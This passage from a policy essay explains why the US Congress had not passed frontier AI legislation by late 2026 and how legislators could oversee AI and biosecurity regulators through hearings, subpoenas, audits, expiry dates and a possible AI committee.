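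The European Parliament had the same difficulty. Its committees spent months arguing over which of them should lead on the AI Act, which delayed it, but two committees eventually took joint charge and the Act passed.

A crowded calendar is an even weaker explanation. In mid-September Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited lack of time as a reason not to expect a vote on AI. Over the next three months, Congress passed a law of nearly 500 pages that speeds up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. Its sponsors had introduced it in September, two months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that the Senate approved it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later.

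The permitting law amends several major environmental statutes, so it is also evidence that Congress can legislate on a subject that spans several existing laws. The comparison with AI is slightly unfair, because members had argued about permits for years and already knew what each side wanted. The European Union took three years to move from proposing the AI Act to adopting it, and a Congress lasts only two. Lack of time may explain why a bill from July did not become law by December, but Senate Democrats had already convened technology leaders to discuss AI legislation in 2023.

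Lack of expertise does not explain Congress's inaction well either. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. State legislatures generally have smaller staffs than Congress, yet three of them passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 drew on a report that the governor commissioned from outside experts. Legislators also needed to know less because they required developers to write their own safety plans.

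The drawback of that approach in biology is that the state laws name biological weapons but do not specify a test, a comparison group or an unacceptable result. A legislature with more scientific help might have told an agency to set them. A shortage of expertise did not stop these states from passing laws, but it can make a law vague.

### Industry lobbying

In the clearest example of successful lobbying, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress in 2025 to drop a measure that would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. At a hearing a year later, the measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The new chip bills reached the final negotiations after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy weakened the company's position.

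Frontier model developers have been less uniformly opposed to regulation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators. Republican congressman Brian Fitzpatrick argues that companies want rules because none of them can risk slowing down alone (CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). But a developer can sincerely want a federal law and still lobby for one that is easy to satisfy and overrides stricter state laws.

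In the states, lobbying seems to affect how strong a law is more than whether it passes. Leading developers opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower and less strict bill that Anthropic supported. New York legislators also gave up their ban on unreasonably risky releases. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

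Advocates of regulation, as well as industry opponents, can stop a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The ban was part of the most detailed federal safety proposal then available.

### State law and the president

That campaign is one sign of how much support the bill's sponsors have lost over the override clause. Many Democrats and safety advocates objected to the clause, but without it the bill would have lost much of its appeal to companies and to Republicans who want a single national standard. Trahan changed the clause, but her Republican co-author had not endorsed the new version.

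Other legislatures avoided this conflict by acting early. SB 53 overrides any new rules that California's cities and counties might make on the same risks. This was politically easy for its sponsors because local governments had hardly begun to regulate frontier models. The EU AI Act likewise limits what member states may do, but few of them had AI laws to defend. Congress is trying to write a national rule after three states have passed frontier laws, so almost any version would leave someone worse off.

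The dispute over state law only partly explains why Congress has stalled, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not depend on overriding state law and also failed to advance. Trump's opposition extends beyond state regulation. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, said the same week that AI companies could regulate themselves.

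Congress never sent Trump a frontier AI bill to sign or veto. His views probably mattered earlier, when Republican leaders were deciding which bills to schedule, but his influence is hard to separate from theirs because many of them also preferred promoting AI to regulating it. Trump will support a bipartisan bill when he likes what it does. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) describes his warm praise for the permitting law and its Democratic sponsors.

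Where AI laws passed, the executive was willing to accept one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act itself, and Governors Newsom and Hochul each rejected or weakened a stronger bill before signing a milder one. Britain's government has the votes to pass a frontier AI law but has not introduced one, which also suggests that executive support matters. These cases are too few to prove that presidential opposition, reinforced by like-minded leaders in Congress, caused the stall there, but it seems the best explanation. The conflict over state law is the next most likely cause, and lobbying made both obstacles harder to overcome.

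The elections remove only some of these obstacles. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, but they will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most legislation. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

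A law on DNA screening should be easier to pass than one on frontier models. Congress could pass it without settling the fight over state AI laws, leading AI executives and DNA manufacturers have asked for it, and the president's November policy already imposes similar rules on federally funded buyers. Yet Congress had not enacted S. 3741 by early December, which suggests that ordinary inertia matters too, since none of the larger disputes explains the delay very well.

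## How a legislature can supervise the overseers

Congress has overseers to supervise even if it passes no AI law. CAISI tests models, NIST is writing the rules for DNA screening, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict a chatbot. A law such as the FRONTIER Act would add an official with much greater powers. Either way, legislators have to judge the work of people who know more about it than they do.

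### What each link in the chain knows

A legislature usually delegates decisions to an agency because the agency has more expertise, but that expertise also makes the agency hard to check. An agency that oversees AI has the same problem with the developer, which holds the model, the training data and the records of what users ask. A private evaluator sees part of this, the agency sees the evaluator's report, and a congressional committee sees whatever the agency passes on. If the developer, the evaluator and the agency each passed on 80% of the warning signs they knew about, the committee would hear of about half of those the developer knew about.

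Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Another assumes that legislators' scrutiny is enough to limit the problem. Neither assumption is safe for AI and biology, because even honest officials may be unable to see what a developer has left out.

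Some evidence suggests that legislative scrutiny works in general. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for the job. But most government programmes fail in ways that somebody notices, so this evidence may not apply to the oversight of AI systems used in biology, where failures could go unnoticed.

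### Regular inspection and waiting for complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what the agency is doing, complain about it and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz think Congress has good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing decisions that nobody objects to, whereas complaints direct them to decisions that bother constituents.

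Oversight that relies on complaints works badly for rare, catastrophic harm. If an agency lets a company release a model with weak biological safeguards, nobody is hurt until someone uses the model in an attack, and by then a complaint is too late. A committee that relied on complaints would also mostly hear that regulators were too strict. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, dozens of executives and experts objected and a customer sued within two weeks. If the department had overlooked a dangerous model instead, its developer would have had no reason to complain, and the future victims would not have known they were at risk.

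In a milder example from biosecurity, an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah spent about a decade shipping anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead but were not. A private laboratory in Maryland exposed the problem in May 2015, when it found that its sample could grow. A House subcommittee held a hearing that July. Nobody had died, so officials could still correct the mistake, but they might not have that chance with a virus that spreads between people.

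Patrols can find mistakes even when no one has been hurt. Suppose an agency makes 40 decisions a year about whether models' biological safeguards are adequate, and gets four of them wrong. Auditors who re-examined 10 of the 40 at random would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. They would still need the expertise to recognise the mistake.

Alarms can help if people who see problems early can raise them. In September 2026, a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning prompted a burst of proposals in Congress. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. The FRONTIER Act would let both developers and members of the public report safety incidents to the under secretary in confidence, but it would require the under secretary to review only the developers'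 reports. Someone in Congress also has to respond to an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that formal controls on agencies sometimes work only if individual legislators step in, and that scholars know much less about when they do.

### Hearings and subpoenas

A hearing is the quickest tool. It makes officials explain a decision in public and can reveal facts that a written order omits, such as the lack of interagency review before the June controls on Anthropic.

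Outside experts can also put proposals to members directly, as Pannu did at a hearing in December 2025. John Joyce, the physician who chaired the hearing, said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems are adequate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

A public hearing is a poor place to discuss exactly how a model helped a tester grow a virus. Committees can vote to close a hearing, but members may then have to judge technical claims without their usual advisers. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. A member briefed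 in secret on a biological test could easily be in the same position.

A subpoena can compel testimony or documents, such as an evaluator's full report. The majority party usually controls the subpoena power. A letter from individual members, like the one to Lutnick about the June controls, has no legal force. Democrats will run the committees from January, and Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Lau and colleagues, has suggested they would issue many subpoenas.

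Officials can resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which belongs to the same administration, decides whether to prosecute a refusal. Suing to enforce the subpoena can take so long that an AI model could be obsolete before the officials testify. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.

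Companies have fewer grounds for refusing to give a committee documents. Trade secrecy is generally not a valid reason, although the company and the committee often negotiate how the committee will protect the information. If a document contains hazardous biological information, it would be safest for cleared staff to read it in a secure room and keep no copy.

When Congress gives an agency a power, it can also require the agency to share information about how it uses that power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks for it. The committee must keep companies' confidential information secret unless it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest.

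Lau and colleagues report that in November the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The FRONTIER Act has no similar clause on access. It exempts evaluators' reports from public records requests. That exemption does not stop committees from obtaining the reports, but the Act does not require the department to provide them.

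### Budgets, reports and audits

Agencies have to justify their spending requests every year, so Congress can see from the budget what they plan to do and roughly how many staff they have for it. Congress can reserve money for a particular task, such as biological testing, or withhold some of it until an agency delivers a report. But spending on classified work usually appears only in annexes that few members read, and the cost of staff CAISI borrows probably appears in other agencies' budgets. Budget cuts are also a poor way to correct a testing body whose main fault may be that it tests too little.

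Required reports give Congress information without anyone having to ask. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would report each year, starting by January 2028, on the safety incidents reviewed. The information would be anonymous and aggregated, and would leave out trade secrets, developers' methods of preventing risk and anything that could endanger public safety. Legislators might learn that five incidents had occurred but not that four were at the same company. A confidential version for the committees could name the companies without publishing anything dangerous.

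The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give Congress more help in writing a permanent law. The energy secretary would have to draw on the programme's test results when recommending future oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine an agency's files, and it has found weaknesses in biosecurity. In 2017 it reported that the Select Agent Program was not fully independent, because the departments that run it also own some of the laboratories it inspects. In 2023 it criticised the health department for not defining when research is "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Both audits concerned how officials made decisions, so GAO could publish them without describing a dangerous experiment.

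The same approach would suit AI, but the FRONTIER Act calls for GAO reports only on the market for private evaluators. Congress could also have GAO re-examine a random sample of the under secretary's own decisions. Such audits often take a year or more, so they are better at finding a pattern of mistakes than at stopping an individual mistake. GAO has a general right to see agencies' records but not companies', so it would need a further legal power to inspect a developer.

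### Confirmation and expiry dates

Senate confirmation lets senators examine a nominee's expertise, investments and views before the nominee takes office. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here, since nominees don't have to reveal test results to explain how they would make decisions. But the Senate would not vote on the officials who matter most. The FRONTIER Act would have the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary for AI security. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would likewise have the secretary, acting through another under secretary, appoint the director of a federal AI centre.

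Senate confirmation does not protect officials from dismissal. Congress made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention subject to confirmation from January 2025. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez that July, and the White House dismissed her less than a month later. She then gave a Senate committee her account of the dismissal. A fixed term would offer more protection if the law limited the reasons for dismissal and the courts upheld those limits.

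An expiry date forces legislators to review a power they have granted. It also gives the agency a reason to share information with them, because it will need their votes to keep that power. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years, while the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Secrecy can make renewal hard to judge, because the best evidence of whether a testing programme has worked may be classified, and most members will not have seen it.

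Congress may also fail to act in time. Lau and colleagues report that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after repeated deadlocks over its renewal. Intelligence agencies expected to continue their surveillance until March 2027 under existing certifications. An AI testing programme might have no similar way to continue after a lapse, so the law should provide for a short automatic extension.

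### Broad grants of power after Loper Bright

Legislators decide how much discretion to give an agency, and since 2024 they have had to state it more explicitly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

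The case, which somewhat resembles the proposals for private AI evaluators, concerned a Commerce Department rule that made owners of herring boats pay for observers to monitor their fishing. The law let the department require observers but did not clearly state who would pay for them in that fishery. A law that requires AI companies to admit evaluators should therefore state who pays for them.

Under Loper Bright, Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a law, and words such as "appropriate" still leave the agency room for judgment. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given good reasons. If Congress adopted Pannu's proposal and told CAISI to define a narrow class of risky biological models, a court would probably leave much of the detail to CAISI. But if Congress merely told an agency to regulate "frontier models" and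 the agency included a university's genome model, a court would decide for itself whether the term covered that model.

The decision matters less for scientific findings, because courts still give some deference to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model helps novices grow a virus. The commerce secretary could expect little deference on what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act, which is a question of law. The Supreme Court also wants clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, which is another reason to state plainly any power to stop releases.

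Congress could define the harm it wants to prevent, name the agency that may set the tests and thresholds, and require regular reviews of both. Very precise statutory wording would soon become outdated because models and tests change quickly.

### Scientific expertise in Congress and Parliament

Congress cut much of its own expertise in the 1990s. House committee staff fell from about 2,000 at the start of the decade to about 1,250 in 1995, and GAO lost roughly a third of its staff over the decade. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit, 83% of senior staff considered it very important that congressional staff have the knowledge and skills to support members, but only 15% were very satisfied that they did. That gap is large, although the survey is old and measured opinions rather than ability.

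The best-known loss was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. Twelve members of Congress, split equally by chamber and party, governed it. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Its 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction examined which steps in making biological weapons were difficult and what signs a weapons programme might leave, and both questions are still central to assessing uplift.

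Critics complained that OTA's reports took too long, often about two years, and duplicated other bodies' work. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so an appropriation could bring it back.

GAO now does much of this work. Its science and technology team started in 2019 with about 50 people and grew to more than 100 within a few years. One of its early assessments covered machine learning in drug development. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the need for more scientific advice, and in 2019 the academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA.

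The Congressional Research Service works faster, updating its brief on AI and biosecurity 11 days after the White House released the November DNA policy. But the brief relies on Anthropic's own report for its account of how people got around the company's biological safeguards. The Service's analysts can explain published findings to members but do not test models themselves.

Congress can also recruit experts for a limited period. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary legislative-branch body whose commissioners include members of both chambers and people from industry, universities and government. This mix helps turn advice into legislation. NSCEB lists four bills that follow its recommendations on biological data, including one to sequence the genomes of organisms on public lands.

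All four would make biological data more plentiful or easier to use, which reflects the commission's purpose of advancing biotechnology as well as securing it. The commission has been a good source of proposals, but that purpose makes it less suited to judging whether a regulator is strict enough. Its expertise will also disperse when it closes, unless committees or GAO hire its staff.

The British Parliament has had its own science office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It has a small permanent staff and takes doctoral students on short placements. Its briefings, many about four pages long, are reviewed by outside experts and do not recommend a policy. They help members ask better questions, but the office works mainly from published research and interviews, so it could not check a secret evaluation by the AI Security Institute.

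Legislators would most need a few people who understand both biology and machine learning, hold security clearances and do not work for the agency under review. None of these bodies clearly provides them. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, a team of 12 inside GAO would cost about $4.2 million a year. The team could serve every committee, including any new one on AI.

### Proposals for an AI committee

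Several senators asked for a Senate select committee on AI in late 2026. Ben Ray Luján proposed one in September, two weeks after a similar request from Ruben Gallego (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that AI was advancing faster than Congress's committees and technical experts could consistently evaluate it. His committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate work on AI, but existing committees would keep their roles.

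Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to create a select committee. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported the idea and called for a joint committee of both chambers, according to WFTV. The other, Chuck Schumer, had not taken a position when Senate Democrats chose him on 1 December. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) also favours a joint committee, but it focuses mainly on AI that automates AI research rather than biology.

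Rivalry among existing committees could block these proposals too. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. A new committee might also achieve little. Hindustan Times notes that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps.

Some House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Democratic and Republican co-chairs. They plan to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to share.

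The most powerful precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977. It had nine members from each chamber. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and its members and cleared staff could learn secrets that the rest of Congress did not know.

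The joint committee had much better information than most committees, but critics thought it grew too close to the agency it supervised. Many of its members were enthusiastic about nuclear technology, and the committee sometimes pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to expand its programmes faster. A 1957 law named after two members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, limited the industry's liability for accidents. Because so much was secret and the committee controlled nearly all atomic legislation, few other legislators could effectively challenge it.

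The 2026 proposals are much weaker. Luján's letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction, and other committees would keep their powers. His committee would be less likely to dominate its subject, but the proposal would not require agencies to tell it anything. Agencies' duty to inform the atomic committee was that committee's most useful feature. Congress could impose the same duty without creating a new committee, as it did when it required intelligence agencies to inform the existing intelligence committees.

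If Congress creates an AI committee, it could rotate the members, as the House has long done on its Intelligence Committee. It could also let the health and science committees see the same information, so that members with different interests could challenge the new committee's conclusions.

### When an evaluator finds serious biological uplift

Suppose that on 1 March a private evaluator finds that a very large developer's unreleased model makes novices several times as likely to complete important steps in producing a dangerous virus. The model's safeguards are easy to get around.

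Current federal law does not require anyone to tell Congress about the finding. The evaluator works under contract and would normally report only to the developer. If CAISI had made the finding, it could tell the Commerce Department, but the June 2026 restriction would prevent it from publishing the finding. If an intelligence agency had taken part through the TRAINS taskforce, the intelligence committees might hear about it, but they do not oversee the Commerce Department. Other members of Congress would probably learn of the finding from an employee or from the documents the developer published with the model, perhaps months later.

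A chair who heard in time could question the company's executives, subpoena the report and urge the commerce secretary to use export controls. A confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse the evaluator from answering the subpoena. But the committee could not itself stop the release, and Congress would be unlikely to pass a law within a few weeks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that considered the risk imminent would have until 4 March to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The bill does not require anyone to notify Congress at that point. State attorneys general could sign up to receive evaluators' reports and referrals, so some state officials might learn of the danger before any member of Congress.

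If the secretary issued a provisional order on 10 March, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the two Judiciary Committees would receive it by 13 March. They would also get the preliminary reasons and any technical assessment, with a classified annex if necessary. The Senate's health committee and the two intelligence committees are not among the recipients. The secretary would have to publish a final order but not a provisional one, so at first the four committees might know more than anyone else outside the executive branch, the company and the states that had signed up.

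If the secretary took no action, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress about the finding. The twice-yearly reports cover orders and related proceedings, and the annual report covers safety incidents, which do not include a worrying test result. The developer would have to publish a summary of the evaluator's next regular report, but it could redact sensitive details. The committees would therefore see the secretary's decisions to act but not the decisions to do nothing, which companies are least likely to complain about.

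| | Present law | FRONTIER Act, with an order | FRONTIER Act, without an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in Congress must be told | Nobody | Four committees | Nobody |
| When members learn | Perhaps at release or through a leak | Within three days of the order | Perhaps when the developer publishes a summary |
| What they receive | Company documents or an informal briefing | The order, its reasons and any technical assessment | A general account with redactions |
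| What they can do | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas and press officials to act | The same, and challenge the reasons before any renewal | The same, if they know what to ask for |

Members could not issue or cancel an order themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision and cannot do so by a vote of one chamber. The committees' influence would come from questioning the secretary before the model was released, so they would need to hear about the finding early.

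A small amendment could arrange this by requiring the secretary to notify the committees of each referral from an evaluator within three days and to give them a written explanation of any decision not to issue an order within two weeks. The notice could identify the company, the type of ability and the strength of the evidence without describing how the testers got the model to help. Cleared staff with scientific training could read the full report in a secure room and advise the chair and the senior minority member before they questioned the secretary in a closed session.
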